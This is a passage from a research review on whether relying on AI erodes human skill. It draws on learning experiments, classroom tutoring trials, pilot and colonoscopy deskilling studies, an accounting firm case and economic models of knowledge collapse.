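|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

Hints removed most or all of the harm, but pupils who got them still did no better on the test than pupils without AI, despite having solved more than twice as many practice problems. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both AI groups were far ahead.

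In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. Participants worked on problems with or without GPT-5, which already had the correct solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The session took about 15 minutes.

| Task | People analysed | Solved afterwards (AI group / no AI) | Skipped afterwards (AI group / no AI) |
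|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by using the AI. The repeat experiment used an unassisted pretest instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

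A fourth experiment found a weaker effect. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 graduates solve logic puzzles in which they put six objects in order. For 20 minutes, some could give up a few points to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object. In the final test without help, all groups were equally accurate, but those who had been able to get help for a few points took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had help. They also improved less over the session on a combined measure of speed and accuracy, though the evidence for that difference is weak.

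### Ways of using AI that preserve learning

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the developers who had AI and sorted 24 of them by how they used it.

| What the developer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
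| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The twelve developers in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people who had no AI. The other twelve averaged 33%. Having the AI write the code didn't always prevent learning, since the two highest scorers did that and then asked it questions. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference.

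These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the AI. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The fractions experiment shows how much this can matter. In the repeat, the 12% of the AI group who said they had not used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that had no AI. Both had practised without help, so the AI can't easily explain the difference. Probably the non-users were more capable or determined, or this group of 37 people did well by chance. Their pretest scores were not significantly different.

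The 61% who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, 12 points fewer than the group without AI. People who asked for hints did about as well as that group. If asking for answers was the only harmful use, it would have to lower those people's scores by about 10 points on average to produce the overall gap of 6 (6/0.61 ≈ 10). Most of their 12-point shortfall could therefore be an effect of the AI.

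In the puzzle experiment, how often people asked for help did not predict how much they improved, once Wu and colleagues accounted for initial ability and independent effort. People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more. This too is a correlation, but it suggests that beginners should attempt a problem before asking for help.

The Turkish trial is stronger evidence because the researchers decided which pupils got hints. AI can also make learners think more. A trial described by AEI, an American think tank, used AI to choose practice problems at the right difficulty for each student. Students given these problems spent more time on them, made more attempts, and scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten final exam taken without AI. Complete beginners gained the most.

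Even an ordinary chatbot can help beginners learn. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial in which off-the-shelf AI raised undergraduates' unassisted scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gain was still there a week later and was larger for students who had asked the AI for explanations than for those who had it write for them.

### Why the classroom trials disagree

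Three large trials reported in 2026 appear to contradict one another. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* reports a substantial gain in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, found a small gain in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, found a large loss at the University of Maryland.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
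|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes | Pupils behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
| AI | Gemini in a tutoring mode, in lessons led by teachers | Khanmigo, a tutor built into Khan Academy's practice exercises | A GPT-4o assistant on the course website |
| Comparison | Usual lessons | Usual remedial sessions, some with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
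| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Use | 69% of pupils reached 12 hours | The median pupil messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 on a mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a mathematics test | −0.37 in final grades, in sections of the same course |

The learners in Sierra Leone used the AI far more than those in the other two trials. Teachers wrote the opening prompts, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Guiding questions appeared in 76% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in only 2%. An outside company set the tests, and testing finished within five days of the last lessons, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials.

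A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but only the AI classes got devices and were asked to use the new lesson format, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the AI. Google stresses that the teachers were essential. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so AI may have helped more there than it would in schools with plenty of them.

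Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Google estimates that a pupil one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and a pupil one standard deviation below average about 0.06. This gap is bad for equality but might help a skill survive, because in the treadmill model a skill depends on its best learners rather than its average ones.

The Tennessee result provides little evidence about how well AI teaches, because the pupils rarely asked it anything. Khanmigo would not give answers, and pupils messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI, so they probably came from the extra practice. Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that a keen student could use the tool well,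 but that most students don't.

Oreopoulos and Low also describe a smaller experiment in the same district, in which some pupils had to use an AI tutor after each mistake. AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right. Its effect on a test a week later was positive but too small and uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

Teachers and software design can increase how much pupils use an AI tutor. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a mathematics tutor called Goblins that an Arizona district offered to 6,000 pupils. Teachers chose the problems, and pupils could talk to a cartoon of their own teacher. Half the pupils solved at least two problems a week with it, and they scored higher than similar pupils who used it less. Pupils were not randomly assigned to use it, so those who used it more may just have been more motivated.

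The Maryland result is the hardest to believe. The education researcher Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that a tool so few students used should have had little effect. If the whole loss fell on the 15% who used the assistant, each would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37/0.15), enough to drop from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. The assistant also wasn't much of a tutor, because it gave direct answers by default, and at the end of the term only two instructors had it set to guide students instead.

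The assistant could still have done harm if its presence changed how instructors taught or how students approached the course. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Students who used the assistant were more likely than non-users to report asking their instructors fewer questions. If the assistant caused this, it matters for passing on skills, because Collins's laser builders learned what they needed by questioning people who already had a working laser. But with only 30 instructors, differences in teaching or grading could also have produced much of the result. The trial is weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, and it doesn't show the effects of a tutor that students actually use.

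Trials of AI built for teaching have mostly found benefits:

- *A purpose-built physics tutor.* Two Harvard lecturers compared their own AI tutor with an active-learning class, using 194 students, as Harvard Gazette (2024) reported. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students learned about twice as much from the AI, measured by an immediate test.
- *AI against human tutors.* *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Students made equivalent gains with AI and human tutors.
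- *Revision for British school science exams.* In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils offered an AI tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. But 31% of pupils dropped out before the final test, more of them from the comparison group.
- *Tutors designed by instructors.* *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers tools such as a programming partner that explains errors but doesn't write code for graded work.

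These results suggest that AI can do some of the teaching that experts do. But the tests mostly cover codified knowledge, such as physics problems and exam questions, so they don't show whether AI can pass on tacit knowledge.

### Four objections to the evidence of harm

People who lose their AI halfway through a task may do badly because they are annoyed, not because they have learned less. This is a fair objection to the experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues, who removed the AI without warning and paid the same for right and wrong answers. Giving up certainly caused some of the loss. Dividing the problems solved by the problems attempted shrinks the gaps from 17, 6 and 13 points to about 12, 4 and 7, so giving up seems to explain a third to a half of the difference. Some of the rest could come from people who tried less hard without skipping problems. Annoyance is a less likely explanation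 for the developers' results, because their quiz was a separate stage and the gap was largest for the kind of problem they had practised least.

Another objection is that the trials test things people no longer need to do. Few adults have to divide fractions by hand, and a developer with a good AI system may never need to know Trio. Liu, Christian and colleagues reply that children need fractions to learn algebra, but their participants were adults. The objection is weaker against the developers' quiz, because Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code and tested whether people could understand it and find its faults. People need those skills to check an AI's work, so the loss matters as long as someone has to check it.

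Some of these trials used older models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but mistakes don't seem to have been the main problem. GPT-5 had the correct solutions in the fractions experiments, and the simulated AI in the puzzle experiment was never wrong. A more capable AI may leave a beginner with less to do. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with AI agents, which can do a programming task with little human involvement, though they didn't test any. Better models could also make better tutors, so the difference between good and bad ways of using AI could grow.

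The most serious objection is that the experiments were short. Many tested people within minutes, when a temporary dip in effort looks the same as a failure to learn. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, argues that researchers should test people after a delay, on new problems, and compare AI users with people who practised alone and people who didn't practise at all. Without the last comparison, a low score doesn't show that AI made anyone worse. The developers who used AI may have learned a good deal about Trio, but less than the others. Trattner also cites an experiment on decision-making in which people did better with AI and showed no change in skill afterwards.

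### From an hour to a career

The trial closest to an apprenticeship lasted three months and involved 133 patent lawyers. Riva and colleagues report that AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no gain on average. The juniors apparently didn't lose any skill, but their better drafts were a poor measure of what they had learned. The seniors may have learned more from the AI's drafts because they could already tell what was good about them. Other workers have retained more of the benefit, including customer-support agents, who kept part of their gains during AI outages.

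In the longest study, which Trattner summarises, Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months and compared those who took up AI at different times. They estimate that AI raised homework scores but lowered scores in closed-book exams and, later, in entrance exams. This is the same pattern as in the Turkish trial, over a much longer period. But the study was not randomised, so pupils who started using AI early may have differed from the rest in ways that changed over time, and the estimates depend on assumptions about those differences.

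No trial has yet followed beginners who work with AI until they become experts. We don't know whether the early losses build up, fade as people learn to use AI better, or disappear when harder work forces them to catch up. We would need to know this to estimate α in the treadmill model, because α measures how far learners fall short after their whole training, not after an hour. The trials also don't show whether people who learned with AI could later teach others.

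A long trial would be hard to run because people in the comparison group would have to avoid AI for years. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of participants used AI after being told not to, even though the task was short. A more practical design would let every trainee use AI but randomly assign them different kinds. A law firm or software company could give half its recruits an assistant that answers immediately and the other half one that prompts them to try first, then test both groups without AI every year.

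## Do experts lose skills that they hand to machines?

Experts have an advantage over the beginners in these trials because they learned the work before a machine took it over. They may still lose the skill afterwards, a concern that predates modern AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where designers automated whatever they could and left people to do the rest.

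Automation left operators mostly watching the machine and taking over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that this removes the practice they need for the hardest moments of the job. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. After years of only watching, a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. They also need to know what the plant has been doing, and those who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

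A more reliable machine can make the problem worse, because the operator gets even less practice. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching it to manual.

Bainbridge also reported a concern about the next generation of operators. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and the plants were "riding on their skills". Their successors would not have those skills, which develop only through use and feedback. People who are taught such skills in a classroom without practice understand and remember little. An automated plant could therefore run well for decades before anyone discovered that the skills had not been passed on.

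### Which skills pilots keep

Bainbridge's paper was mainly an argument, but researchers have since tested parts of it on pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with and without its automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, and all had trained thoroughly in flying by hand and navigating by radio beacons. But only two ever practised flying without either the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to move the controls, and none still practised navigating by beacons alone.

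The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. As they approached the airport area without those two aids, they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses, 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. With the autopilot on, they strayed from no courses, 4 speeds and 1 altitude. These differences were not statistically significant, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate loss of skill.

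Navigation without the flight computer went much worse.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tuning in a radio beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Staying above the minimum permitted altitude | 3 |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 |

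Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error. Almost all the pilots could still work the radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out their position and decide what came next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then made some instruments give false readings. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When one altimeter went wrong, five of the 16 pilots failed to check it against the others, and all five strayed from their altitude. Another test was especially hard because every airspeed reading was false. Fifteen pilots came close to a stall, and half of them set off the stall warning at least four times.

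The thinking skills fared worse partly because people forget them faster. In a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues describe, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. Movements that people have practised until they no longer think about them seem to survive long gaps, whereas thinking skills need regular use however well people first learned them.

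Automation doesn't have to stop people from using a skill. Airlines expect pilots to follow what the flight computer is doing and check its calculations, which should keep their thinking skills in practice. But when researchers asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about, their minds were off the flight 20% of the time with the computer and 5% without it. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect these pilots had stopped following the computer's work and lost the skill as a result. It's also possible that they were less attentive to begin with.

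A larger gap in the study is that nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so their errors on the day don't show how much skill they had lost. More practice may not be a simple cure, because pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

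These results only partly support Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to fade as well. But the pilots are a good example of her first generation, because on average they had spent about a quarter of their flying hours in aircraft without a flight computer. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring findings about hand flying may not apply to future pilots who get less training in it.

### The dispute over colonoscopy

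The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that could become cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors' skill is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it for some colonoscopies but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. According to a summary by the gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the whole drop was a loss of skill,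 the doctors missed an adenoma in about one patient in 17 that they would have found a few months earlier. The confidence interval is wide, from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to one of 10.5.

Critics have raised three main objections. The first is that the earlier and later patients differed. Men made up 38% of the first group and 45% of the second, but this should have raised the detection rate, because men are more likely to have adenomas. The fall also remained after Budzyń's team adjusted for recorded differences such as age and sex. Unrecorded differences are a greater worry because, as Zhou points out, it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

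Budzyń's team also did not report withdrawal times, meaning how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out. If doctors were busier in the second period, they might have found less simply because they hurried. But if they hurried because they had become used to the AI's help, AI would have made them worse.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that in the same study neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the first result is weak evidence against a loss, because adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about a fifth is proportionally the same as the fall in the detection rate, and it only narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas held steady, and doctors found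 cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after. Any loss of skill therefore probably affected the detection of smaller growths.

UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* goes further in the other direction than the data allow. In an interview it includes, a gastroenterologist says that the best doctors declined the most, but the study had too few examinations to compare individual doctors.

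A longer study in Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one centre for three years after AI was put in half of the examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better, and the weaker ones stayed about the same.

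Henry and East questioned this result in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) because doctors found more of the dangerous growths in the rooms without AI, including 31 invasive cancers compared with 16. They suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small and that the cancers, about two centimetres across on average, were too large for AI to make much difference. The patients in the two groups probably differed in some way that the matching had missed. That is a reasonable answer, but it also makes the study's favourable result less certain. Distraction while the AI is on is also a separate problem from deskilling.

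Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve through experience, which could hide a loss caused by AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* and report a newer trial from Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

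| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with over 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors showed no significant loss. Three of them found polyps less often afterwards and three more often. The less experienced doctors showed almost no change when each was compared with their own earlier results. As a group they seem to have kept some of the benefit of AI, but mostly because those with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase.

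The Norwegian trial is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish study. The trial's confidence interval for the experienced doctors still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Polish doctors were also still using AI in their other examinations when their unassisted performance fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is removed. A separate study found that people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping them. Doctors who had got used to searching less could probably resume their old search habits faster than they could relearn a forgotten skill.

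The Norwegian experts may also have been at little risk of losing skill, since their results did not improve with AI and they may not have relied on it much. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors and found that those early in their careers relied on the AI, while most of the oldest group found it distracting and stopped using it. By that pattern, the Polish doctors should have been among the least affected. But their trial assigned AI to some of their examinations, so they may have been less free to ignore it.

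The Polish study remains an early warning that nobody has confirmed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four medical databases in July and August and found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill by using AI.

### An accounting firm without its software

Deskilling may go further when people give up a task almost completely for years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) describe such a case in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, at an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. They went there to study automation more generally, and learned of the problem when experienced accountants said they struggled with work they used to do.

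The accountants tracked how clients' buildings, machines and vehicles lost value over time. National rules for company accounts and for taxes treat this loss differently, and the differences build up from year to year. There is little official guidance on how to reconcile them, so accountants learn mostly from experience. In 2008, the firm bought software that did the calculations and produced finished tax reports.

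The software worked so well that the accountants stopped checking it. They rarely opened the feature that explained its calculations, and one answered questions from the tax office by pasting in text from the software. The firm made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. It encouraged but did not require the rest to attend outside training. One accountant remembered losing interest during the internal sessions because the software already took care of everything.

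After seven years, managers replaced the software with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's computing. They had not realised how much the accountants depended on the old software. The employee who knew the rules best disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had made one of the yearly adjustments, because the old software had always made it and some of the accountants did not know the adjustment existed. The firm had to call in consultants from the company that had sold the old software.

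Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a vicious circle. Handing over a burdensome task makes people complacent, so they pay less attention to how it works and forget how to do it. Doing the task by hand then becomes even more of a burden, which gives them another reason to rely on the machine. Managers become complacent too, because good results give them no reason to insist on training.

Two of the accountants had joined the team at about the time the software arrived, and they never came to know the difficult cases as well as a colleague with longer experience did. Their problem was therefore partly never-skilling, not only deskilling. The firm did not notice either problem while the software was running.

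The staff did recover their skills, by studying old records, the software's manual and the tax rules, asking colleagues in other departments and taking compulsory courses. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. All this comes from interviews at one firm, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. In a later article, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the manager in charge still thought the software highly beneficial and blamed complacency for catching his team off guard.

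### Experts as teachers

An expert who has lost a skill will probably teach it less well. None of the pilot, colonoscopy or accounting studies measured this, because they tested or interviewed the experts and not the people who learned from them.

The treadmill model gives an idea of how much it could matter. Suppose experts lose an amount *D* of their skill between learning it and teaching it. Beginners then copy a weaker performance, and the change in average skill per generation becomes

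−α − *D* + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Deskilling therefore has the same effect as making the skill harder to copy. In the earlier example, with α at seven times β and 1,000 learners, the skill improves by 0.48β a generation. It would stop improving if the best practitioner lost 7% of their lead over the average before teaching. With 5,000 learners, the loss would have to be about 25%.

These figures are for the case where every expert declines equally. If half of them kept practising and lost nothing, beginners could learn from the best of that half, provided they knew which experts had kept the skill. The loss would then be no more than 0.69β a generation, the same as from halving the number of learners, however much the other experts had forgotten.

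People can also teach a skill they no longer perform well, as many sports coaches do. An expert who is out of practice may still recognise a mistake and explain how to correct it. Collins's failed go-betweens and the less experienced robotic surgeons in Beane's study are only a rough guide to such experts, because neither group had lost a skill it once mastered.

The study of pilots does suggest which skills would become harder to teach first. A captain who has relied on automation for years could probably still demonstrate a smooth landing by hand, but might be less able to show a junior pilot how to keep track of the flight or diagnose a strange reading. Beginners are also less likely to learn these skills by watching, because they are mostly mental.

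Hospitals could test the effect on teaching directly by randomly assigning trainees to learn colonoscopy either from doctors who use AI every day or from doctors who don't. None of the trainees would use AI themselves, so any difference in their results would come from their teachers.

The accounting firm's case is the closest thing to evidence so far. While the software was running, the rest of the team had little reason to learn the rules, since one colleague already knew them and the reports came out right. When that colleague resigned, the team lost its internal teacher. It recovered by learning from documents, outside courses and people elsewhere who still knew the work, which was possible because some other accountants had not given up the task.

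## Can reliance that is sensible for each person drain shared knowledge?

Each of the accountants had good reason to rely on the software, but trouble arose because nearly everyone did. Anthropologists and economists have modeled when this happens, and the oldest of their models doesn't involve machines.

### Rogers' paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers compared two ways of learning. People can find something out for themselves, which takes effort, or copy somebody else, which takes none. In his model, copying saves effort but doesn't make the population better off, because the world changes and copied knowledge goes out of date.

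Suppose that knowing the right way to do a job is worth 1, finding it out subtracts 0.3, and the right way has a 5% chance of changing each generation. People who find it out for themselves always end up with 0.70. Copiers copy a random person from the previous generation. They get 1 if that person was right and the right way hasn't changed since, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the long-run results for different mixes of the two groups.

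| Share who find out for themselves | Average payoff to copiers | Average payoff to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 12% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The population does best when about 40% of people find things out for themselves. At that point, copiers get 0.88 and everyone else gets 0.70, so people keep switching to copying, which leaves fewer people bringing in fresh information. The switching stops when about 12% still find things out for themselves, because copying no longer gives a better result. By then, everyone gets what they would have had if nobody had ever copied.

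Skills decline in Henrich's treadmill model because copies are worse than the original. In Rogers' model, people can copy perfectly, but some of what they copy is no longer true.

### Copying from an AI

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Katherine Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added an AI to a simulation of this kind. People who tried to learn for themselves succeeded about 63% of the time. The rest could copy another person or ask the AI without effort, and after each round the AI took on the average knowledge of the population. The population ended up no better informed than if everyone had learned alone. Making the AI easier to learn from or more reliable than human teachers didn't change this, because it only pooled what people already knew.

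Making the AI unavailable whenever it was likely to do worse than a person learning alone didn't help either. When Collins and colleagues tried this, people used the AI much less, but the population knew no more in the end. The rule applied only when learning alone was the better choice, and the population was already shifting back to learning alone in those conditions.

Checking the AI's answers did help. In this version, people take the AI's answer, test it, and learn for themselves if it fails. If the AI is right 58% of the time, which was the population's average without checking, a person who checks is right about 84% of the time (1 − 0.42 × 0.37). The AI then learns from better-informed people, so its answers improve too. Checking breaks the paradox because people can copy the AI and still find a new answer when its answer is out of date. The benefit was smaller when the world changed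 very fast.

People in that simulation can recognise a wrong answer without losing any payoff. Using the same numbers as in the table above, Le worked out what happens when checking lowers a person's payoff. If each check lowers it by 0.05, the average payoff settles at 0.93 instead of 0.70. Some people stop checking because the AI has become good enough to trust, but enough continue. If each check lowers it by 0.21 or more, the paradox returns. Le also found that the strict result depends on everyone finding learning equally hard. When the difficulty of learning varied from person to person, the average payoff was 0.84 with an AI and 0.70 without one, and the people who found learning hardest gained the most.

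For professional skills, the main issue is how difficult the results are to check. Anyone can test a recipe by eating the result, but a radiologist who never learned to read scans has no easy way to tell a good finding from a bad one. Never-skilling would therefore remove the easy checking that resolves the paradox.

Collins and colleagues tried a version in which using the AI makes people worse at learning alone. Each use cut a person's chance of learning successfully alone by 10%, so after seven uses it had fallen by more than half. Even with checking, the population ended up knowing less than it did when using the AI caused no harm. Its knowledge recovered when people could also learn from each other, which took more effort but didn't weaken their ability to learn alone. This remedy depends on skilled people still being available to learn from.

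### How good advice could use up general knowledge

People in Rogers' model either learn or copy. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) let people choose how much effort to make. They distinguish general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both, and the model assumes that knowing the symptoms is worth nothing to someone who doesn't understand the disease.

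The argument then runs as follows:

1. Effort on a case produces both kinds of knowledge. A software engineer who tracks down a rare fault repairs one system and also learns something that would help other engineers.
2. People make the effort for the sake of their own case. Each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to matter to that person, so people learn less than would be best for everyone, even without AI.
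3. AI gives good advice about the case. The better the advice, the less a person gains by adding their own effort, so they make less.
4. Less effort adds less to general knowledge, while the old stock goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear.
5. With less general knowledge, understanding a case is worth less, so effort falls again.

Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort. Let *X* be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precise the community's shared estimate is (one divided by its variance). Let *E* be what this generation's effort adds, and *d* how much the world changes between generations. The next generation starts with

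1 / (*d* + 1/(*X* + *E*))

If the world didn't change (*d* = 0), the stock of shared knowledge, *X*, could never shrink. When the world does change and *X* is small, people have to add about *dX*² to keep the stock steady, so a community with a quarter as much knowledge needs only a sixteenth of the effort to maintain it.

But people also have less reason to make that effort. When the stock of knowledge is small, cutting it to a quarter halves the reward for working on one's own case. If halving the reward cuts effort to exactly a sixteenth, the stock just holds steady. Economists call this an elasticity of 4, because ½ to the fourth power is a sixteenth. If effort responds less than that, a small stock grows back, but if it responds more, the stock dwindles to nothing, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. For a collapse to happen, a 10% cut in the reward would have to reduce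 effort by more than about a third.

When the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge has a tipping point. A community that starts above it settles at a high level of knowledge, and one that starts below it slides to zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge falls to zero in every community, whatever its starting level. When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but no AI of limited accuracy can eliminate it. In both cases, under a mild technical condition, welfare rises with accuracy up to some point and then falls.

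This is a loss of up-to-date knowledge more than a failure to pass on skills. In the model, each generation inherits the whole stock of knowledge without being taught, so any difficulty in passing it on would add to this loss. The result also assumes that AI doesn't supply general knowledge itself, although real systems explain diseases in general as well as individual cases. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for AI that makes general knowledge easier to pool, and find that accurate advice still drives the stock towards zero unless pooling improves fast enough as accuracy rises.

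### Making AI less accurate on purpose

For the high-elasticity case, Acemoglu and colleagues derive a remedy they call garbling, which adds random noise to the AI's recommendations. A regulator would first suppress the recommendations completely, so that people had to learn for themselves and general knowledge could recover. Once that knowledge was safely above the tipping point, the regulator would allow AI again, but only up to the accuracy that gives the highest long-run welfare. The plan fails if so little knowledge is left that it can't recover even without AI.

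For very large communities with an elasticity above 4, the paper's formulas put the best accuracy at between 80% and 100% of the level that causes complete collapse. A regulator who capped accuracy a quarter above the best level could therefore allow that collapse.

The welfare measure also leaves out the transition, because it averages over an endless future. A ban of any finite length therefore does not lower measured welfare, even though patients would get worse diagnoses while it lasted. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) includes the transition in a related model, where AI learns from records of people's work. When all beginners enter with little skill, an ideal planner would cut the average use of AI from 88% to 39%. People would eventually be about 12% better off, but the gain shrinks to about 0.3% once the years of rebuilding are included.

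Improving how people share what they learn looks like a better remedy. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, it always raises welfare and lets a community tolerate more accurate AI without withholding good advice from anyone. But the accuracy a very large community can tolerate rises slowly, with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge.

### Why a manager who foresees the loss may accept it

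So far the harm has come from people ignoring their effect on others. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, show that a skill can also run down when a single decision-maker foresees everything. Their model has one worker with skill *s* (1 is full skill), who hands a share *u* of the work to AI:

output = (1 − *u*)*s* + (*a* + *bs* − *gu*)*u*

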